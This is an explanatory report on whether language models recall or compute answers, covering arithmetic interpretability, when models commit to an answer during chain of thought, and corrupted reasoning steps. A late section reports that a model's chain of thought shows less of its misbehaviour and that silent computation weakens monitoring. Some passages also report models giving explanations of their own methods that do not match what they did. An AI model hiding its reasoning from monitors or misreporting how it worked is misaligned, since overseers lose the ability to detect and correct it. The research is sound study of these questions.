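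Other reasoning prompts are better because the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. They give a few sentences in a language such as Chickasaw with English translations, and ask for a translation of a new sentence. But these puzzles also differ from recall questions about France in length, vocabulary and difficulty, so a component that handles unfamiliar words could be mistaken for a reasoning component.

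Fartale and colleagues conclude that early layers mainly handle recall and later layers reasoning, but their own check doesn't support this well. When they repeated the analysis on different subsets of the prompts, the layers that consistently favoured reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, while the 15 that favoured recall were spread from layer 3 to layer 25.

### Removing memorised text

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) started from passages that OLMo 2 7B had certainly memorised. The model's training data is public, and the model could continue these passages word for word.

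To find the weights responsible, they used curvature, which measures how sharply a model's predictions get worse when its weights change in a particular direction. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 passages, while another has a curvature of 100 for one memorised passage and 0 for the other 999. The average curvature is 1 for the first direction and only 0.1 for the second. Removing the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore erase memorised passages and leave abilities used across many passages mostly intact.

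Merullo and colleagues did this in three of the model's 32 layers. The model reproduced 99.9% of the test passages exactly before the change and 3.4% afterwards. They then tested the model's other abilities.

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
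| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Performance fell more on mathematics than on factual recall, and hardly changed on logic. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has 80 and Toulouse has 160. The edited model's reasoning matched the original's word for word until it had to add the three numbers, when it gave 220 instead of 260.

Merullo and colleagues consider it possible that the model had been recalling its sums, but they also suggest that exact arithmetic may need specialised machinery that most text doesn't use. Memorised sums and specialised machinery would both have low curvature when averaged over ordinary text.

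Their results for facts suggest that the method separates common from rare more than recall from computation. The model has to recall all of these facts, but its accuracy barely changed for the most common types, such as a country's largest city, and fell by 78% for the rarest, such as the name of a company's chief executive. The logic scores may also seem more robust than they are, because some of the tests have only two possible answers. A model that originally scored 60% on a true-or-false test would keep about 83% of that score just by guessing, since guessing gets about 50% right.

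### Do classifiers detect a process or a type of question?

*RADAR* (2025) describes a classifier meant to detect contamination by recognising recall inside a model. It uses 37 measurements, such as how narrowly the attention heads focus and how early in the layers the model becomes confident. After training on 30 prompts, it correctly classified 93% of 100 new ones. Its accuracy was 76.7% on the 30 prompts the researchers considered ambiguous.

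These figures are weak evidence of how the model produced its answers, because the paper assigned the correct labels by type of question. It counted "2 + 2 equals" as recall and "What is the sum of 10 and 15?" as reasoning. It also counted "The capital of France is" as recall and "If X is the capital of France, then X is" as reasoning, although both depend on the same memory. Four of the five reasoning prompts that the paper prints begin with "If", so a classifier that only detected that word might do quite well. The model was DialoGPT-medium, a small chatbot from 2019 that may not have been able to solve many of the problems.

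The result on ambiguous prompts is worse than it appears. The paper also reports 97.7% accuracy on recall prompts and 89.3% on reasoning prompts. With seven errors on 100 prompts, this means one error on 44 recall prompts and six on 56 reasoning prompts. All seven errors were on ambiguous prompts. If all 50 prompts in the "clear reasoning" and "complex reasoning" groups were labeled "reasoning", then only six ambiguous prompts were, and the classifier got all six wrong. Always answering "recall" would then have scored 80% on the ambiguous prompts.

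Contamination is the ambiguous case, in which a question seems to need reasoning but the model has memorised the answer. To show that a classifier detects recall, researchers would have to test it on questions of the same type that differ only in whether the model has memorised the answers. They could invent an operation like Rickard's, in which 4 # 17 is 31, train a model on the rule and the answers to half the problems, and see whether the classifier can separate that half from the rest. They would then test the same classifier on a different invented operation. The model would probably be more confident about the memorised answers, so the classifier might detect only that some problems were easier. To check for this, researchers should also compare problems on which the model was equally confident.

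### How a model adds 36 and 59

Arithmetic is the best place to study how a model reaches an answer, because researchers know what the steps could be. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. They approximated its calculations with a network of features, units that each respond to a recognisable pattern, and followed which features activated which others.

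The model added 36 and 59 along two paths at once. On one path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The rough estimate only needs to be within 5 of the true sum, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart.

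The model has memorised that adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 gives a number ending in 5, and it uses this fact in many situations. The same feature was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, whose sum ends in 8, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

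When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1. They had found no sign of this method in the trace. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, but learned to add separately, as training adjusted its weights until its answers were right. Similarly, people who say they remembered an answer may have counted too fast to notice. But the model gave its explanation after answering in one word, so this result doesn't show what happens when a model writes out the steps first.

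### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had already found that models add without following a standard procedure. The study examined individual neurons in Llama 3 8B and three other models as they answered problems such as 226 − 68. Llama 3 reads each of these numbers as a single token, so it can't easily line up the digits in columns.

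They found neurons that each followed a simple rule, or heuristic. One neuron raised the scores of all answers between 150 and 180 when the correct answer was in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. No single rule identifies 158, but several together can. For example, if one neuron raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180 and another raises those of answers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 are raised by both. A third neuron for answers from 140 to 165 would then put 158 ahead of the other two.

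About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance, and 91% of them matched a heuristic the researchers could describe. Disabling the neurons for one heuristic hurt accuracy more on problems where that heuristic applied than on others. When the model made a mistake, the relevant heuristics were usually present but gave the correct answer too little support. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

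They looked only for heuristics that people can recognise, and they accept that models that read one digit at a time may work differently. A network can learn a proper algorithm. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out the algorithm it had learned. They then copied it into a larger model, which reused it for subtraction as well. But the small transformer had learned only addition, whereas a general model learns arithmetic along with everything else in its training text.

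### What mistakes in arithmetic reveal

Most models' weights are private, but their mistakes can still give clues to how they calculate. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested GPT-3.5 on sums of numbers with seven to nine digits. The model read long numbers in groups of three digits from the left, so 8302080 became 830, 208 and 0. When the answer had more digits than either number being added, its groups no longer lined up with theirs, and accuracy fell to about 8%. In almost all the wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. Adding commas, which made the model group the digits from the right, raised overall accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%.

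Singh and Strouse argued that such a regular mistake is evidence of a systematic procedure, because a model that matched each sum to similar ones in its training data should make more varied errors. This seems right, though a regular mistake doesn't show what the procedure is.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, explain a different mistake, in which one digit is off by one. They studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from the left, so it has to know what will carry over from columns it hasn't written yet. Take 123 + 392 + 136. The tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the amount flowing into the hundreds column is

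14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

Rounding this down gives a carry of 1. The hundreds digit is then 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the sum is 651.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this amount with some random error and then rounds it down. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.1. An amount of 1.51 is almost five standard deviations from the nearest whole number, so the carry will nearly always be right. An amount of 1.98 is only 0.02 below 2, so the model will carry 2 instead of 1 about 42% of the time. The model's mistakes did cluster near whole numbers, as this account predicts. A lookup table wouldn't produce this pattern, because its errors wouldn't depend on how close the amount is to a whole number. Sometimes when the model wrote the wrong digit, a probe could still read the correct one from the same hidden state.

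Multiplication produces another kind of mistake. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested small models on 16,991 multiplication problems and examined which digits were wrong. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, its digit had the same parity as the correct one (both odd or both even) 92.7% of the time. For 47 × 23, which is 1,081, it would be much more likely to give 1,061 than 1,071. Random guessing would match parity about 44% of the time, because four of the nine wrong digits have the same parity as the right one.

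The model seems to track the digit's parity (whether it is odd or even) more reliably than the digit itself. It could find the parity without working out the digit. Both 47 and 23 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so their product leaves a remainder of 1, as 3 × 3 does. A number that ends in 1 and leaves a remainder of 1 must have an even tens digit. Bolton and colleagues didn't look inside the model, so it is unknown whether it uses anything like this method. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* looked inside models and found that some layers mostly estimate the size of a sum while others work out properties such as its parity.

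The pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models (68% to 70%) and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B, perhaps because those two got so many answers wrong that they were close to guessing. In the highest columns, Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits were usually off by one instead. Its wrong answers differed from the correct value by only 1.1% on average. If the model had recalled the answer to a different problem, we wouldn't expect that answer to be so close.

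### From memory to a rule

Small networks can memorize answers first and learn a procedure later, the reverse of how people usually learn arithmetic. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers on part of the table for an operation such as addition on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. The networks soon got every training example right but failed on the rest of the table. Much later, after long training with no apparent progress, they began to get the missing entries right too, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

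The usual explanation is that the network contains two competing solutions, memorised answers and a general rule. Memorised answers are quicker to learn, but they need more storage with each new example, while the rule needs the same amount however many examples it covers. Training often includes a penalty on large weights, which favours the solution that needs less storage, so the rule gradually replaces the memorised answers.

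The order may differ because people and networks have different constraints. A child who counts to 7 spends time on every count, so remembering the answer saves her effort. A network's forward pass takes the same time whether it looks up an answer or calculates it, so switching to memory doesn't make it faster, but switching to a rule frees storage.

Large language models may not go through such a clear switch. Nikankin and colleagues tested snapshots of Pythia 6.9B from different points in its training. The heuristics accumulated gradually, and disabling them ruined the model's arithmetic at every stage tested. They found no earlier mechanism that the heuristics had replaced. But they started with the first snapshot that was already good at arithmetic, so they could have missed an earlier period of memorising.

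### A difference of kind or of degree?

Recall and computation often look like two ends of a scale in this research. Hong and colleagues found that questions GPT-4o rated as needing more reasoning also lay further along their direction, with programming tasks near the middle. Merullo and colleagues also describe a spectrum, from reciting text through arithmetic and factual recall to logic. Claude's addition falls in between, since the model neither looks up the whole sum nor follows a textbook algorithm.

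This still counts as computation under this report's definition, which depends on whether the model has stored the answer to the whole problem or only pieces that it can use in other problems. If the problem changes to 36 + 58, the last digits give 4, the estimate drops slightly, and the answer becomes 94.

Knowing whether a model recalls or computes its answers lets us predict how it will fail. Suppose a model has answered 47 × 23 correctly and is then asked for 48 × 23, which is 1,104.

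| How the model got the first answer | Likely mistake on 48 × 23 |
|---|---|
| It recalled the whole answer | 1,081, the old product |
| It combined heuristics | A near miss, such as 1,124 |
| It followed long multiplication | A single slip, such as 1,004 after a missed carry |

The old product is easy to recognise, but a single wrong digit could come from either a heuristic that gave the right digit too little support or a slip in a reliable procedure. To tell these apart, an evaluator could test the model on longer numbers. A model that has mastered long multiplication and writes out the steps should still work, with occasional slips, while heuristics that fit numbers of a certain size should fail.

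The two views are compatible if the scale measures how widely a model can reuse what it has stored. Remembering that 36 + 59 = 95 helps with one sum, or two if the numbers can be swapped. Knowing that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5 helps with 200 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A rule for carrying helps with nearly half of them, and with longer numbers too. Researchers can measure this reuse by disabling the component an answer depends on and counting how many other answers change. If only that answer changes, the model was probably recalling it.

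## Does a model have its answer before it writes out its reasoning?

A reasoning model that writes out 47 × 23 step by step may have had 1,081 available before it wrote anything. To find out, researchers look for the commitment point, the earliest point in the chain of thought where they can extract the final answer.

### Three ways to find the commitment point

One way to test this is forced answering, which cuts the chain of thought short and makes the model answer immediately. Tamera Lanham and colleagues used it in 2023, under the name "early answering", to test whether models rely on their written reasoning. The method is simple, but the interruption puts the model in an unusual situation, and the model may fail to give an answer it would have reached a moment later. The opposite mistake is also possible, because if the model has already written 1,081, a correct answer shows only that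 it can copy the number.

In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked for copying by recording whether the correct answer had already appeared in the text. Nemotron-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, often wrote the correct answer within the first fifth of its chain of thought and then continued, so its early answers were mostly visible in the text.

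Another way is to train a probe to predict the final answer from the model's hidden states. This doesn't interrupt the model, but it requires access to the model's internals. A probe can also predict the answer from clues that make it likely, before the model has settled on it.

The third way uses a second model, called a monitor, which reads only the text so far and reports which answer, if any, the text has reached. If a probe or forced answering finds the answer well before the monitor does, the first model had an answer that its text didn't yet show.

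Researchers also disagree about what counts as commitment. Suppose an evaluator interrupts a five-sentence chain of thought about 47 × 23 after each sentence:

| Sentences written | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 1,061 | 1,081 | 1,071 | 1,081 | 1,081 | 1,081 |

Parekh and Goyal would put the commitment point at the first correct answer, after sentence 1, and count the other four sentences as theatre. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, use the last change of answer instead, so they would count only sentences 4 and 5. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) similarly looks for when the model's preference among the possible answers becomes stable, and compares that with when the answer appears in the text.

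Parekh and Goyal's definition also misses early commitment to a wrong answer. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), an open model had to choose between walking and driving. Driving was correct, but the model chose walking in 194 of 210 responses, and letting it reason before answering barely helped. Most of the responses never reached the correct answer, so they have no commitment point under that definition, even though the model was consistent from the start.

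### Easy questions and hard ones

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used all three methods on two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The questions all had four options and came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

Ordinary probes, which read the hidden state at a single token, did little better than chance. The researchers therefore used attention probes, which learn to pick out the most relevant tokens and combine their hidden states. They trained these probes to predict the option the model would eventually choose, whether or not it was right, from MMLU responses cut off at random points. The monitor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could answer "N/A" when the text didn't yet point to an option.

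On MMLU, the probes and forced answering identified the final choice with high accuracy from the beginning, while the monitor needed much more of the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues call the MMLU pattern performative reasoning and the GPQA pattern genuine reasoning.

To summarise the difference, they measured how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose at each stage of the chain of thought, then averaged the differences between the two rates.

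| Difference in slope, probe and monitor | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The slopes differ a lot if the probe is right 90% of the time throughout while the monitor climbs from 10% to 90%, and not at all if both climb from 30% to 80%. But the difference would also be zero if the probe stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout, so R1's difference of 0.012 doesn't prove that its text disclosed all the information the model had. The contrast between MMLU and GPQA is also much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose GPQA figure is about half its MMLU figure.

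Boppana and colleagues suggest that the two benchmarks differ because MMLU mostly requires recall, while GPQA requires several steps of reasoning. That is plausible, but MMLU is also easier, and a model that computed the answers to easy questions without writing out the steps would produce the same pattern.

Model size also seems to matter. The researchers compared R1 with four smaller models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained to imitate its output. On MMLU, the probe for R1 quickly reached high accuracy, while the probe for the smallest model started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the reasoning. This suggests that a large model can answer some questions at once that a small model has to work through. But the trend isn't smooth, because the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter models gave similar results. R1 was also trained differently from the smaller models, so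 size may not explain the whole difference.

### Changes of mind

Reasoning models often write things like "wait" or "let me reconsider", which is misleading if the answer is already settled. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark every reconsideration, sudden realisation and return to an earlier step in R1's MMLU responses. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe was at least 90% confident in one answer throughout. Those responses had 0.020 marked events per step, compared with 0.045 in the others.

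Changes of mind are therefore about twice as common when the model is less certain. The rates don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot, because the confident responses still have nearly half as many per step.

When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one option stayed above 90%. On a question about Python 3, by contrast, the probe's prediction was at first the option that would be right in Python 2. It changed at around step 38, when the model wrote about the difference between the versions.

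Whether the probe or the text changed first varied by model. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered its answer twice as often shortly after a shift in the probe as at other times, so the text may have reflected a change that had already happened. In GPT-OSS, the text tended to change first. The results also depended on how large a shift the researchers required and how many steps they allowed between the two events, so they drew no general conclusion about which comes first.

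### Answers that exist before the first word

Boppana and colleagues tracked the answer through the chain of thought. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) looks for the answer at the last token before the reasoning begins, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". The researchers tested five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible or whether a statement about history contains an anachronism.

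They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a question the model goes on to answer "yes" gets a higher probe score than one it goes on to answer "no". An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was at least 0.98 for anachronisms and for questions about acceptable social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 for sport, and 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction.

Cox and colleagues say the probes scored low on logic probably because the models computed those answers as they wrote, since written reasoning helped most on that task. But it helped almost as much on sport, where the probes did much better. Averaged over the five models, it raised accuracy by 9.7 points on logic and 9.4 on sport. An answer that a probe can predict before the model writes its reasoning may therefore be only tentative, and the reasoning sometimes corrects it.

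The researchers tested whether the probe's direction affects the answer by adding it to the hidden states while the model wrote. This often reversed a correct answer, and did so more often than adding a random direction of the same size. The reasoning also changed. One model, pushed towards "yes" on a question about Lionel Messi, wrote that he is a basketball player. In other cases the model stated true facts and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them.

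The experiment shows that the direction affects the answer, but not that the answer was fixed before the reasoning began, because the researchers steered the model at every token of the response. Changing the hidden state only at the colon would test this better. In a reasoning model, steering rarely reversed the answer.

### How much text follows the decision

Datta and colleagues measured how much models write after they last change their answer. They made each model answer after every sentence of its reasoning and ignored changes that lasted only a few sentences. For Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, they report that the answer changed on only 32% of questions and that the model wrote an average of 760 tokens after the last change.

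The 32% figure combines very different tasks. The model's answer changed at some point on about 1% of questions where it had to choose a software tool and on about 76% of mathematics problems with numerical answers. The 760-token figure apparently leaves out questions where the answer never changed, since the whole chain of thought would count as coming after the decision on those questions.

Within mathematics, models also commit to an answer later on harder problems. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) found that models committed 13% of the way through their reasoning on the easiest problems in MATH-500 and 63% of the way through on the hardest. Even on hard questions, models can still write a lot after they settle on an answer. Datta and colleagues found that 32% to 67% of the reasoning tokens came after the answer last changed on three harder benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond.

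If the later text is unnecessary, stopping early should reduce accuracy only slightly. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 when the probe reached a chosen level of confidence and used the probe's prediction as the answer. At 95% confidence on MMLU, this saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. At 80% confidence on GPQA-Diamond, it saved 50% of the tokens and kept the same share of accuracy. In their abstract, they report savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Datta and colleagues saved about 500 tokens per question with Qwen3-4B and lost less than 2% in accuracy.

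The later text can still be useful, since some of it may check the answer. Skipping checks that would have caught an error probably explains part of the small losses in accuracy.

Parekh and Goyal trained models to stop sooner. They used forced answering to label the steps after the commitment point, then trained a probe to recognise such steps. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer earned no reward if the probe classified too much of the reasoning as coming after that point. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the share of responses that the probe flagged fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. A separate model, without access to the probe's scores, rated 73% of the reasoning faithful, up from 49%. Penalising length alone shortened the responses but raised the flagged share to 37.4%.

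The other results are less impressive. On GSM8K, the reported reduction of about 100% was a drop from three flagged responses in 500 to none. On LiveCodeBench, the new method's final accuracy was 18.3%, compared with 21.4% for ordinary training, although it had done better at its best point during training.

Even if a model never wrote out reasoning after it already had its answer, we still wouldn't know whether it had recalled or computed that answer. A model that wrote down 1,081 and stopped could have done either.

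### Committing early and saying so

A figure for how much reasoning is "performative" is hard to interpret without its definition. Parekh and Goyal flagged only 1.6% of responses on MMLU-Redux before applying their method, while R1 was confident from beginning to end on 41% of the MMLU questions in *Reasoning Theater*. The two studies used different models and different measures. Parekh and Goyal gave each MMLU response a single score and set a strict cutoff.

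In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to estimate when a model had committed internally to the correct answer. They measured the share of questions on which this happened by the middle of the chain of thought, and the share of steps on which the internal signal and the text agreed, meaning that both had reached the answer or neither had. Across 56 combinations of model and benchmark, the two shares had almost no correlation (0.048).

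Only the first of these measures early commitment. The other measures whether the text keeps pace, and three imaginary ten-step responses show how the two can come apart:

| Committed internally at | Answer written at | Committed by the middle? | Steps that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Step 1 | Yes | 100% |
| Step 1 | Step 10 | Yes | 10% |
| Step 10 | Step 10 | No | 100% |

An evaluator who knows that a model commits early therefore can't tell whether its text hides the fact. She has to measure both.

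Some of the missing correlation may also be noise. In one response that Li and colleagues describe, the model derived a minimum value of 16 in one step and stated it in the next. The lens gave the answer a probability of 0 during the derivation and 1 during the statement. The lens seems to have detected that the model was about to write "16", not that the model had solved the problem.

### Recalled or silently computed?

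A model that has an answer early may have recalled it or computed it without writing out the steps, and neither forced answering nor a probe can distinguish the two. To find an anachronism, for example, a model might recall that someone had pointed out the mistake, or recall two dates and compare them.

Liu and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations using three models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and 250 GSM8K problems in 11 languages. For each model and language, they selected the problems that the model got right at least once in ten attempts with no written reasoning. They then made two edited versions of each problem. One changed a single number so that the old answer would be wrong, and the other changed the wording but kept the meaning.

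A model that recalls the answer should often repeat it after the number changes, while a model that computes the answer should stop giving the original one but still get the reworded problem right. The table gives the results in English. The models again had ten attempts, and a single match counted.

| Model | Old answer, number changed | Same, with reasoning | Right answer, reworded | Same, with reasoning |
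|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 31% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 27% | 16% | 86% | 100% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |

About 10% of the number changes left the answer the same, so some of these matches were correct. If the 32B model gave the old answer in all of those cases, it repeated an outdated answer on about 24% of the other problems ((0.32 − 0.10)/0.90). With reasoning, the figure falls to about 11%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models memorised some answers but mostly recomputed them.

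The first half of that conclusion is reasonable, but the second goes beyond the evidence. The researchers counted how often the models repeated the old answer after a number changed, not how often they gave the correct new answer. A model that had memorised only the original problem might respond to the changed version with a random number, which would make it look as though it had computed something.

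For the same reason, the rate of old answers isn't an upper limit on recall, as the paper suggests. Success on the reworded problems doesn't rule out recall either, since a model can remember the gist of a problem.

Some of the drop on reworded problems may also come from how the problems were selected. A model that got a problem right once in ten attempts may have been lucky, and it could fail the next ten even if the problem stayed the same. Retesting the models on the original problems would show how much of the drop is due to luck.

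A better version of the test would also score the new answers. For example, the evaluator could change 23 boxes of 47 pens to 24. If the model still answers correctly without written reasoning, and does so for other numbers too, it is computing silently. If it repeats the original answer, 1,081, it is probably recalling. Any other answer is inconclusive, because it could be a failed computation or a guess by a model that had memorised only the original.

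Forecasting questions offer another check, because a model can't have stored an outcome that hadn't happened when it was trained. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that a forecasting model's immediate answer matched its usual answer on 67% of questions, and on 56% of those about the first quarter of 2026. Reasoning improved its score by only about two percentage points on questions like those it had trained on. If no outcomes leaked into the training data, the model didn't recall the outcomes when it answered immediately, though it may have recalled something close, such as which party usually wins an election.

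### What models can solve without writing

A few years ago, an evaluator could reasonably assume that a model that solved a hard problem immediately had seen it before. Liu and colleagues tested models on translated problems from AIME, the high-school mathematics competition, and found that the models rarely had a correct answer before it appeared in their text.

That assumption is much less safe now. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The earlier models in the comparison could only solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

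The minutes are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, who spend much of that time on false starts. They don't measure how many steps the model carried out. Competition problems and their solutions are widely published, so evaluators need new or altered problems to rule out recall here too. But memory alone probably doesn't explain such a large jump, since earlier models had also trained on vast amounts of published mathematics.

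Silent computation matters for safety because developers read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make this oversight possible are weakening. OpenAI's report on its own tests of Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, likewise says that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. More silent computation could be one reason, but a model could also leave things out of its text without getting better at solving problems silently.

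These changes also limit how far the results in *Reasoning Theater* apply. DeepSeek-R1 needed its written reasoning on GPQA-Diamond because the questions were hard for it. A stronger model may answer many of them right away, as R1 did with MMLU. An evaluator therefore has to test each model on the kind of problem in question to learn whether it needs its chain of thought there.

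## When does the written reasoning determine the answer?

Suppose a model reasons in writing about 47 × 23 and gives the right answer, 1,081. It may have recalled the product and said so, or recalled it but written out a multiplication anyway. It may have worked the product out in the text. Or it may have computed the product silently, perhaps as 35² − 12², but written out long multiplication. The table shows whether each of these four cases is faithful in each of the three senses, assuming that any written arithmetic is correct.

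| How the model got 1,081 | What it writes | Stops once it has the answer? | Steps entail the answer? | Steps produced the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | "I remember this one" | Yes | No steps | No steps |
| Recall | Long multiplication | No | Yes | No |
| Written computation | Long multiplication | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Silent computation | Long multiplication | No | Yes | No |

A model that recalls an answer can still be faithful about where it came from. If it writes "I remember this one," that is a true account, even though the sentence did nothing to produce the answer. Recall can also depend on the written text, as when Gemini named the tenth king of Nepal correctly after listing the earlier ones. A model can also compute an answer and give a false account of how, for example by multiplying internally with one method and writing out another.

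Recall with a written derivation and silent computation have the same entries, so these measures can at best show whether the written steps mattered.

### Corrupting a step

A reasoning step is load-bearing if changing it changes the answer. Jia and Mu (*From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, 2026) tested for this using questions that Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there.

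In one of their examples, a step reads "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8." The corrupted version has her buy 7 apples, for a total of 12. The model might continue as if the total were still 8, which Jia and Mu call silent bypass. It might explicitly correct the 7 to the 3 given in the problem (self-correction), or it might continue from 12 to a wrong answer (error propagation).

The researchers changed a number or an operation in GSM8K's school mathematics problems. They inserted false claims, such as a confident statement that a wrong option was right, into MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. The latter is a collection of difficult tasks that includes logic puzzles and tracking objects as they change hands. This gave the researchers 21,238 continuations to classify.

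| Test | Gemma's original accuracy | Ignored the error | Corrected it | Carried it through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu conclude that a model's answer starts to depend on its chain of thought as tasks get harder for the model. Errors inserted a quarter of the way through the chain also carried through to the answer more often (33.5%) than errors inserted three quarters of the way through (22.5%), partly because more steps remained that could go wrong.

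### Difficulty or the kind of corruption?

GSM8K was both the easiest test and the only one with numerical corruptions, so either could explain its low rate. To separate the two explanations, Jia and Mu inserted false claims into GSM8K solutions and changed numbers in BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic problems. The table shows how often the error carried through to the answer.

| Corruption | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
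|---|---|---|
| Number or operation changed | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False claim inserted | 6.5% | 18.6% |

With numerical corruptions, the rate was sixteen times as high on the harder task. In a regression on 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of corruption for 0.8%.

The regression understates how much the kind of corruption matters, which is very little on easy problems but can be a great deal on hard ones. On multistep arithmetic, switching from false claims to changed numbers raised the rate by 46 percentage points. Switching from GSM8K to this harder task, with false claims in both, raised it by only 12 points. The regression's hardest category contained only numerical corruptions, so it couldn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of corruption type there. Changed numbers did so much damage in multistep arithmetic because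 the task consists of arithmetic. They did slightly less damage than false claims in two other BIG-Bench Hard tasks, counting objects and evaluating true-or-false expressions.

The comparison within MMLU is better evidence that difficulty matters, because every subject has the same four-option format and received the same kinds of false claim. The errors carried through to the answer in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology, where Gemma was 93% accurate, and in about half of cases in college mathematics, where it was 36% accurate. The size of a numerical error mattered little, since adding 1 to a number in a multistep arithmetic problem misled the model as often as doubling it.

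### A reasoning-trained model

Jia and Mu repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and with the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Errors carried through | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Llama was less accurate than Gemma on all three tests and carried more errors through to its answers, as expected if the effect depends on how difficult the questions are for the particular model. The DeepSeek model doesn't fit this pattern. It got only 20.2% of the BIG-Bench Hard questions right to begin with, yet it carried far fewer errors through than Gemma did. Jia and Mu suggest that reasoning training had taught it to check its work.

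That may be right, but the comparison is confounded. The experiment corrupted the numbered steps that the DeepSeek model writes after finishing its main reasoning. By then the model had probably reached an answer, so these steps could affect it less. The experiment also kept only DeepSeek responses with at least four such steps, which left 1,603 continuations and changed the mix of questions.

### Checking the labels

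Jia and Mu sorted the continuations using keyword rules and another language model, Claude Haiku. They then had two people label 500 of Gemma's continuations without seeing the automatic labels. The two people agreed with each other on 97.4% of the continuations, and always agreed on whether an error had carried through. Their answers to that question matched the automatic labels 96.2% of the time.

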